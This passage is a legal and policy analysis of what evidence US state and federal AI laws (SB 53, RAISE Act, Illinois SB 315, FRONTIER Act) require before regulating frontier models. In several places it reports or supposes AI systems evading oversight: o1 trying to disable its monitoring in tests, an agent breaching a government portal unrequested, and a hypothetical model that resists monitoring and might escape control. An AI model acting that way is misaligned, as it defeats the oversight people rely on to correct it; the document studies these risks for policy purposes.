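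Separately, he said he would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant a study of how fast the models' abilities are growing and where they are heading, including forecasts. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and did not ask for documented harm. But he did not describe any finding that would have led him to sign, so legislators could not tell how much more evidence they needed. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes Lofgren as saying that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", but her standard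 was no more specific than Newsom's.

Newsom's two objections are also hard to satisfy together. He asked whether the law should be based on a system's "actual risks" instead of its size. But officials usually learn about those risks from tests, and SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to run them. A law that applied only to models already shown to be dangerous would recreate the Catch-22 over testing in the original Toxic Substances Control Act.

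### What the California report counted as evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of frontier AI policy. While they were finishing it, legislators were still unsure how seriously to take the danger. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's briefing for a hearing that May, called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for now, though possibly catastrophic.

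*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on June 17, rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, also led the *Science* article on evidence and AI policy. The report also accepted comparisons with past technologies, computer models and simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and theoretical prediction. It gave the example that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example is a little too easy, since that prediction rests on well-tested physics, unlike the theories about loss of control.

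#### Three histories

The group drew its main historical lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy.

The internet's designers built its early networks for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of the computers online. The government prosecuted him but did not reform the network's security, and by the time the internet became commercial its weaknesses were very hard to remove. This shows how waiting can make a problem harder to fix, although officials who had acted earlier might not have chosen a better design.

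The tobacco case supports disclosure rules better than it supports acting on predictions, because the harm was documented before regulation began. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came only in 1966. Meanwhile, the companies told the public that the danger was uncertain, even though their own research confirmed it.

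The energy case is the most useful comparison for AI because the evidence consisted of forecasts. Oil companies studied global warming from the 1960s, and Bommasani and colleagues rate ExxonMobil's projections as 63 to 83 percent accurate. The company publicly called such projections speculative. Regulators with access to its research would have had good evidence of a harm that had mostly not yet happened. But climate scientists could check their models against measured temperatures, and AI researchers have no similar record for most catastrophic risks.

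The group warned against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. It also described seat belt rules, building codes and pesticide rules that improved safety and left the products useful.

#### New test results

Besides history, the report cited evidence that had appeared since the veto, most of it from the developers. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Testers had given OpenAI's o1 model information indicating that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal, and in 5 percent of those tests it tried to disable the monitoring.

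Bommasani and colleagues conceded that the examples of deceptive behavior probably did not show immediate risk. The later laboratory trial with novices is also a reason for some caution about the biological findings. Still, both were empirical evidence about where the technology was heading, which is roughly what Newsom had asked for.

#### Advice on disclosure and incidents

Because the evidence was incomplete, the group recommended rules that would produce more of it. The most influential developers were "extremely opaque". On a 2024 index, they averaged 31 percent for openness about their efforts to reduce risk and 15 percent for openness about the effects of models after release. The group wanted developers to tell the public how they acquire data and manage safety and security, what tests they run before release, and what happens afterwards. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers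 and for outside researchers who evaluate models.

For harms that appear after release, the group proposed adverse event reporting, in which a government collects incident reports from developers and others. Existing agencies could then address problems within their powers, and legislators could see where new powers were needed. The group took no position on any bill and, like the *Science* article, did not say how much evidence would justify restricting a model.

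### Three laws that ask for information

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cites the group's report and adopts much of its advice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A risk can therefore qualify even if no such harm has occurred.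 The law does not specify how probable the harm must be.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the bill's liability standard was narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban.

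Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left them out.

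| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for some duties, January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or loss of control | Closely follows California's | Mass casualties or property damage through weapons help, autonomous attacks or loss of control |
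| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, with an annual outside audit of compliance |
| What they report to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Significant safety incidents |
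| Can the state stop a model? | No; it can seek up to $1 million per violation | No; up to $1 million, then $3 million | No; up to $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these states has to prove that a model is dangerous before the duties apply. In California, the duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and the heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed the law despite his earlier objection to judging models by size. The legislature acknowledged that smaller models might become dangerous and told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

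#### Who sets the threshold for danger

SB 53 leaves developers to decide how much danger is too much. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies its models' dangerous abilities and what it does about them. The attorney general can seek a fine against a developer that does not comply.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability and add safeguards to any model that scores above a certain level. If it releases a model without testing it, the state can seek a penalty without showing that the model could hack anything. If the company never made such a promise, the state has no commitment to enforce, even if the model is dangerous. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

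This arrangement avoids the problem that defeated EPA's asbestos ban, since the state does not have to estimate a risk or compare remedies. It also lets the company choose how strict the standard is, and the Illinois audits do not change that. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether developers comply with their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

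Although there are only three of these laws, they may have wide influence. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, though Congress could still override them.

#### Incidents that nobody has to report

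California's rules on incident reports come close to a documented-harm standard. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model each count as a critical safety incident only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

Only the fourth category covers a warning sign. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

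OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not qualify. It injured nobody, and the known facts do not show that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring. SB 1047 might have covered it, because that bill included incidents in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If a law mostly collects reports of injuries, regulators may learn little about the smaller failures that came before them.

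The regular summaries of risks from internal use could fill part of this gap, since they do not depend on an injury. But the state keeps these summaries and the incident reports confidential. From 2027 it will publish only an annual summary of incidents, without the companies' names.

#### The first dispute over compliance

Of the three laws, only California's was in force in 2026. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

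The accusation had no legal force by itself, since only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. But it shows that a case would depend on what a company document meant and what the model could do, which the two sides disputed. Neither side needed to show that the model had hurt anyone.

### Montana and the right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, puts the burden of proof on the government. Officials may restrict the lawful ownership or use of computing resources only when doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar bill, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed their own versions.

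The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the test courts use when a law limits a fundamental right such as free speech. Restrictions on computing in Montana must now meet one of the hardest tests in American law, while economic regulation usually needs only a rational basis, which is one of the easiest to show.

Like a least-burdensome requirement, this test makes the government show that lighter measures would fail. Before Montana officials could prohibit the use of a model, they would have to explain why testing, security rules or a narrower limit would not be enough. A court would probably defer to them less than courts did to EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act, because under strict scrutiny judges decide for themselves whether a restriction is necessary. Montana's test is easier to meet in one respect, because officials do not have to show that a restriction's benefits outweigh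 its costs.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state relied on studies that linked the games to aggression and argued that legislators could make a reasonable prediction from them. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, answered that the state had to identify an "actual problem" and that, because it bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

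A Montana court that followed *Brown* would surely agree that preventing a mass-casualty attack is a compelling interest. But officials would find it much harder to prove that a particular restriction was necessary if their evidence consisted of capability tests, incidents without injuries and forecasts that experts dispute. A record of injuries would be the surest way to satisfy the Act, although the Act does not explicitly require one. For unprecedented harms, the Act could therefore work much like a documented-harm standard.

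The Act has limits. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could override it with a new AI law, and it mainly constrains state agencies and local governments. A constitutional amendment, which some New Hampshire legislators wanted, would bind the legislature too. Disclosure laws like SB 53 might also survive the test, since a company that has to publish a safety framework can still use its computers as it likes. Montana's Act itself requires anyone who puts an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, whether or not such a system has ever failed.

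## Federal AI bills and their standards of proof

Montana wrote its strict test for restrictions on computing into a statute. President Trump set a vaguer national goal in an executive order of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order makes a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" U.S. policy and tells officials to act against state laws that conflict with it.

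The phrase has little legal force. Executive orders direct the government's own officials, and this one expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company could not overturn a federal AI rule by showing that a less burdensome one would be enough. The order puts more pressure on the states, because it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. The task force still needs some other legal ground, such as the Constitution's limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, because a state law is not invalid merely for being burdensome.

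The least-burdensome requirement in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) was much stronger than the order's, because Congress enacted it and courts enforced it. TSCA also required adequate protection, whereas the order does not specify how much protection is enough, so taken literally, the least burdensome framework would contain no rules. The order calls for protecting children, copyrights and communities but does not mention catastrophic risks. If Congress copied the phrase into a statute without specifying a level of protection, judges would have to decide how much is enough.

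### Blocked releases and unstated criteria

By the middle of 2026 the administration was reportedly intervening far more than one would expect from the order. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in officials' attitudes to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. A June executive order set up voluntary security reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

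Voluntary reviews need no evidentiary threshold, since the companies agree to them. But in August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers could not know what evidence would lead the government to block a model or to lift the block. Officials with that much freedom can stop a dangerous model quickly, but they can also stop a harmless one or let a dangerous one through as a favor, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

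### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal attempt to set a threshold is H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues, two from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill grew out of a June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that would have overridden state laws for three years. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

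The July text divides developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a frontier model would have to publish a safety report with each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The largest companies, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safeguards at least every six months.

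Like the state laws, the bill requires no evidence of danger before these duties apply. It goes further than the Illinois audits because the verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it follows its own framework. Daniel King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, partly because it leaves the technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated.

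The bill is also better than California's SB 53 at collecting warnings. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both be reportable even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets loss of control to include any model breaking out of its testing environment. That seems right, although the bill never defines the term, and a company might argue that it never lost control of an agent it could have switched off. The post adds that the government could see a great deal under the bill but "still only act on large events".

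### Benefits against catastrophe

The bill calls the large events catastrophic risks. As in SB 53, these require a "foreseeable and material risk" that an AI system will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by providing weapons help that is not publicly available, carrying out attacks or crimes without supervision, or escaping control.

Under the bill's definition, a risk can qualify before anyone is hurt. The word "material" must exclude trivial risks, but the bill sets no numerical threshold, so the definition leaves about as much room for judgment as Justice Stevens did in the Benzene case.

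The verifiers would apply a second standard. A company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Let B be the model's expected benefits, L the loss in a catastrophe, and p the chance of one with the safeguards in place. The model is acceptable if

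B > p × L, or p < B ÷ L.

For a model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a possible loss of $5 trillion, the limit is

$100 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.02,

or 2 percent. A company could therefore satisfy the standard with a 1.9 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Suppose that it could halve that chance with a $10 million safeguard. The safeguard would avoid an expected loss of $47.5 billion, but the definition would not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The more useful a model is, the more danger the standard permits.

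The bill compares a product's total value with its total danger, whereas TSCA's old balancing test and ordinary cost-benefit review compare the harm a rule would prevent with the cost of the rule. The bill's test is a reasonable way to decide whether a model should exist, but a poor way to decide how safe to make it. The Commerce Department could partly correct this through its minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

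The verifier would also have to estimate p, largely by judgment. The bill requires each report to describe the methods used and any limits on the assessment, but it does not specify what happens if the verifier cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The word "ensure" suggests that doubt should count against the company. A verifier hired by the company may be tempted to resolve doubt in the company's favor, although it could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to fall short.

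A model could stay on the market after failing an assessment. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the verifier's recommendations. The bill sets fines for not replying or for misleading the government, but not for rejecting the advice. Department regulations might require some corrections. Otherwise, the government could stop the model only with an emergency order.

### Emergency orders

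The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger left no time, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing.

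A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. To replace the provisional order with a final one, the Secretary would need a written finding that states its factual basis. The final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding based on current facts. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

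At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending companies suspected of misconduct. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is more likely than not. The Secretary, or an official the Secretary appoints, would also judge whether the evidence was adequate, so the first independent check would come in court.

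The table compares an emergency order with a restriction under the old section 6 of TSCA, which defeated the asbestos ban.

| | TSCA section 6, 1976 to 2016 | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" | A model's development, release or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Balancing | EPA weighed the risk against the chemical's benefits, its substitutes and the cost of a rule | None; the comparison with benefits applies only to the verifiers' assessments |
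| Burden of proof | On EPA | On the Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing |
| Lighter alternatives | EPA had to use the least burdensome adequate remedy and, after 1991, show that lighter ones would fail | The Secretary must describe any corrective action that could remove the risk, but can issue the order without identifying one |
| Court review | Substantial evidence in the whole record, a stricter test than usual | Arbitrary and capricious review of final orders, in one federal court in Washington |
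| Duration | Until EPA changed the rule | Up to 45 days, then 90, with renewals |

The clause on corrective action matters most for speed. Under the bill, the availability of such action "shall not be a precondition" to an order, so the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model before working out which safeguards would make it safe enough. EPA, by contrast, had to analyze less restrictive remedies before it could ban asbestos.

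A weaker form of the least-burdensome requirement applies once an order is in place. The Secretary must lift any part of the order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and must respond within 14 days when a developer requests this. For example, if a company could show that blocking biology questions would remove the danger, the Secretary would have to let it release the model with that block in place. This is sensible because the order protects the public during the search for a lighter remedy.

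Developers can fairly object that, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order unless a final one followed. A Secretary could therefore halt a product for 45 days on thin evidence, then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits the abuse, but 45 days is a long delay for an AI developer.

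### A model that helps with a weapon

Suppose researchers test a new model a few weeks before its release, when nobody has used it to hurt anyone. They give 200 people with little laboratory training a harmless task that resembles the hardest step in making a biological weapon. Of the 100 people with the model and the internet, 30 succeed, compared with five of the 100 with only the internet.

The Secretary would have a good case. The comparison with the internet group shows that the model provides help that people could not easily find elsewhere, and an attack with such a weapon could kill more than 50 people. The release date makes the risk impending. The Secretary could also write a narrow order that kept the model from the public but let approved biologists use it.

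The developer would probably reply that its safeguards block dangerous questions, and the Secretary would have to answer with evidence, perhaps that testers had bypassed the safeguards. The developer could also object that nobody knows how many people would try to build a weapon. The Fifth Circuit might have accepted that objection in *Gulf South*, where it wanted to know how likely an injury was. Under arbitrary and capricious review, a court would more likely defer to the Secretary's prediction, as the Supreme Court deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983.

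Under the old section 6, the same evidence might well have been insufficient. The government would have had to weigh the model's medical value against the risk, and then show that filters, identity checks and every other less restrictive measure would leave too much risk.

### A model that might escape

Suppose a company uses a model only inside its own laboratory. In tests, the model breaks into well-defended networks. In 5 percent of staged exercises, it tries to disable the software that monitors it. Nobody has seen it do anything like this outside the exercises.

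Such a risk is foreseeable, since the bill lists evading control as a route to catastrophe. But the Secretary would also have to connect an escape to at least 51 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The tests show only that the model could break into networks and sometimes resists monitoring. The developer would argue that the exercises were artificial and that the model behaved properly in the other 95 percent.

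Timing would be even harder to establish. In the weapons case, strangers can use the model after its release date, but no comparable date marks when an internal model becomes dangerous. The Secretary could argue that the risk already exists because the model is running on the company's computers today. The developer would answer that it has been running there for months without trouble.

Even if the Secretary won, the order would be difficult to maintain. A two-year suspension would require the provisional order, a final order and at least seven renewals, each with a new finding. The developer could present the lack of incidents during the suspension as reassuring, although it would not be evidence of how the model behaves when it runs. If the Secretary let the order lapse, the ban on repeating a provisional order would prevent the Secretary from issuing another on the same evidence.

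### How close "imminent" comes to documented harm

The outcome of the second case depends on the definition of "imminent catastrophic risk", which is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the definition, read literally, requires the chance to exist now or soon but allows the disaster to be years away. CFC sprays posed such a risk in 1975, although the worst ozone loss was still decades ahead.

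But that reading gives "imminent" almost no meaning, and judges generally assume that every word in a statute has some purpose. Other clauses also support a narrower meaning. A verifier must alert the Secretary if a model's safeguards fall short "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", which implies that they can fall short without posing one. The notice requirement, however, supports a broader meaning. The Secretary must normally give a developer time to fix the problem, so a risk can be imminent without being hours from disaster.

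After *Loper Bright*, judges would settle the question themselves, and some precedents would worry a regulator. In *Reserve Mining*, the Eighth Circuit found that fibers in drinking water endangered health but were not an imminent danger. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the firefighters' challenge to the asbestos rule because their harm was not "certainly impending". A developer's lawyers would surely cite that decision, although it applied a test of who may sue rather than what the government may restrict, and the bill leaves out "certainly".

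The bill's wording does not restore a documented-harm standard. In the weapons case, a good experiment and a release date should be enough. For loss of control, the strict reading would come closer to requiring documented harm, because the most convincing evidence that a model is about to escape is that it has already tried. Under that reading, the Secretary would need at least a precursor that occurred outside a test. A precursor is far less than a catastrophe, but the government would still have to wait for something to go wrong, and the first serious attempt might succeed.

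Congress could reduce the doubt by defining "imminent" differently. Section 7 of TSCA, which lets EPA go to court over urgent dangers, treats a risk as imminent if injury is likely before an ordinary rule could prevent it. The FRONTIER Act could similarly treat a risk as imminent if a catastrophe could occur before the developer or its verifier would detect and correct the problem. An internal model that can defeat its monitoring would fit that definition well.

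The larger gap is that the bill gives the Secretary no direct power over a catastrophic risk that is serious but not imminent. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit the unexplained blocking that ARI described. An administration might still try to avoid this limit by calling a danger grave instead of imminent, but it would need another law to support its action.

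### Models below the threshold

These powers would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The bill's printed text reads "10✖26", which is 260 operations and would cover almost any program that learns from data, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that better methods had improved models more than bigger training runs had in recent years, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic used.

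Under the July text, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against one of those models, regardless of its test results. By Kaplan's account, some of the most advanced models would fall outside the bill, although Rep. Obernolte's office describes it as focusing on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Anthropic would still have duties under the bill for any larger model it had trained.

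The problem would probably get worse. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take about

10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

operations next year, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The bill tells officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold every two years. But it lets them only raise the figure, when greater efficiency is a reason to lower it.

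A model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on how its size compares with that of other models, so one that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when larger ones appear. A rising threshold would spare companies whose models had become ordinary, even if those models were still dangerous. Congress could copy the European Union's power to designate smaller models, or at least allow the American threshold to fall.

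Replacing computing power with a direct measure of ability would be harder. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

The bill could also prevent states from filling the gap. It would override state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, including those in California, New York and Illinois. The clause on incident reports covers incidents involving any "AI model", so states apparently could not impose new reporting duties even for models too small for the federal rules.

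Preemption has drawn the most criticism. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to it and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The computing power threshold strengthens their case against preemption, because a federal law that did not cover many leading models would be a poor replacement for state laws that legislators could amend.

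### The duty of care in the Senate

Senators discussed a different approach in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes their proposal, which would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also override some state laws.

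Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal under which the Commerce Secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would shift part of the burden of proof to the company, but only for its conduct. A developer can document its tests and safeguards, but it cannot prove that no catastrophe will occur. Deciding which steps are reasonable would be difficult because the industry has few settled practices. If courts compared each company with its rivals, they might never require a precaution that none of them took.

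The negotiators had not agreed on which dangers to cover. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, spoke of "biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test whether models pose those dangers or could help with sophisticated cyberattacks. Neither statement included loss of control, the risk for which evidence is hardest to find. A separate bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty to prevent "foreseeable harm to users", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. That standard does not require imminent danger, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be users.

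Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* on September 11 that senators were divided over how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz told them the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. As of early December, neither the Senate proposal nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

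### Amodei's waiting period

AI companies have made some of the strongest proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training.

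Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A large gain in ability would trigger the wait, so the government would not have to show that the model was dangerous. The 90-day notice for new chemicals under TSCA is similar. Experience with that law suggests that a wait is useful only if someone has the data and staff to examine the product in the meantime, which is presumably one reason for the embedded evaluators.

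The power to block training would need its own standard of proof, because the model would not yet exist to be tested and the evidence would have to come from earlier models and forecasts. The word "imminent" would be especially hard to apply, because the danger might begin only when the training succeeded.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that might ruin a smaller competitor. Railway companies once had similar reasons to want limits on road vehicles. But a company's motive does not determine whether its evidence is sound. Legislators can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for its heaviest duties, and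 by having people without ties to the industry choose the tests.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, a step Congress had not taken. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

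To bring such a case under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must meet a kind of documented-harm standard. They must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The loss can be modest. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization could qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits would therefore need to document their own losses from the companies' conduct, but would not have to show that an AI system had injured anyone.

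They would then have to prove, as more likely than not, that developing these models is unlawful, unfair or deceptive. California courts have used a test for unfairness that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, which would again raise the problem of valuing an unprecedented disaster. The leaders' warnings would help show that the danger is foreseeable, since a company can hardly call a risk far-fetched after describing it in public. But the warnings are opinions about probability, and the companies could reply that the same leaders also predict enormous benefits.

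The plaintiffs' greatest obstacle may be the remedy they seek. The law lets a judge stop a practice before a company begins it, so they need not wait for a catastrophe. But they are asking for the most drastic order available, against a whole field of research, on evidence that experts dispute. The judges in *Reserve Mining* accepted that an unproved danger could justify action, but refused to close a single ore plant immediately.
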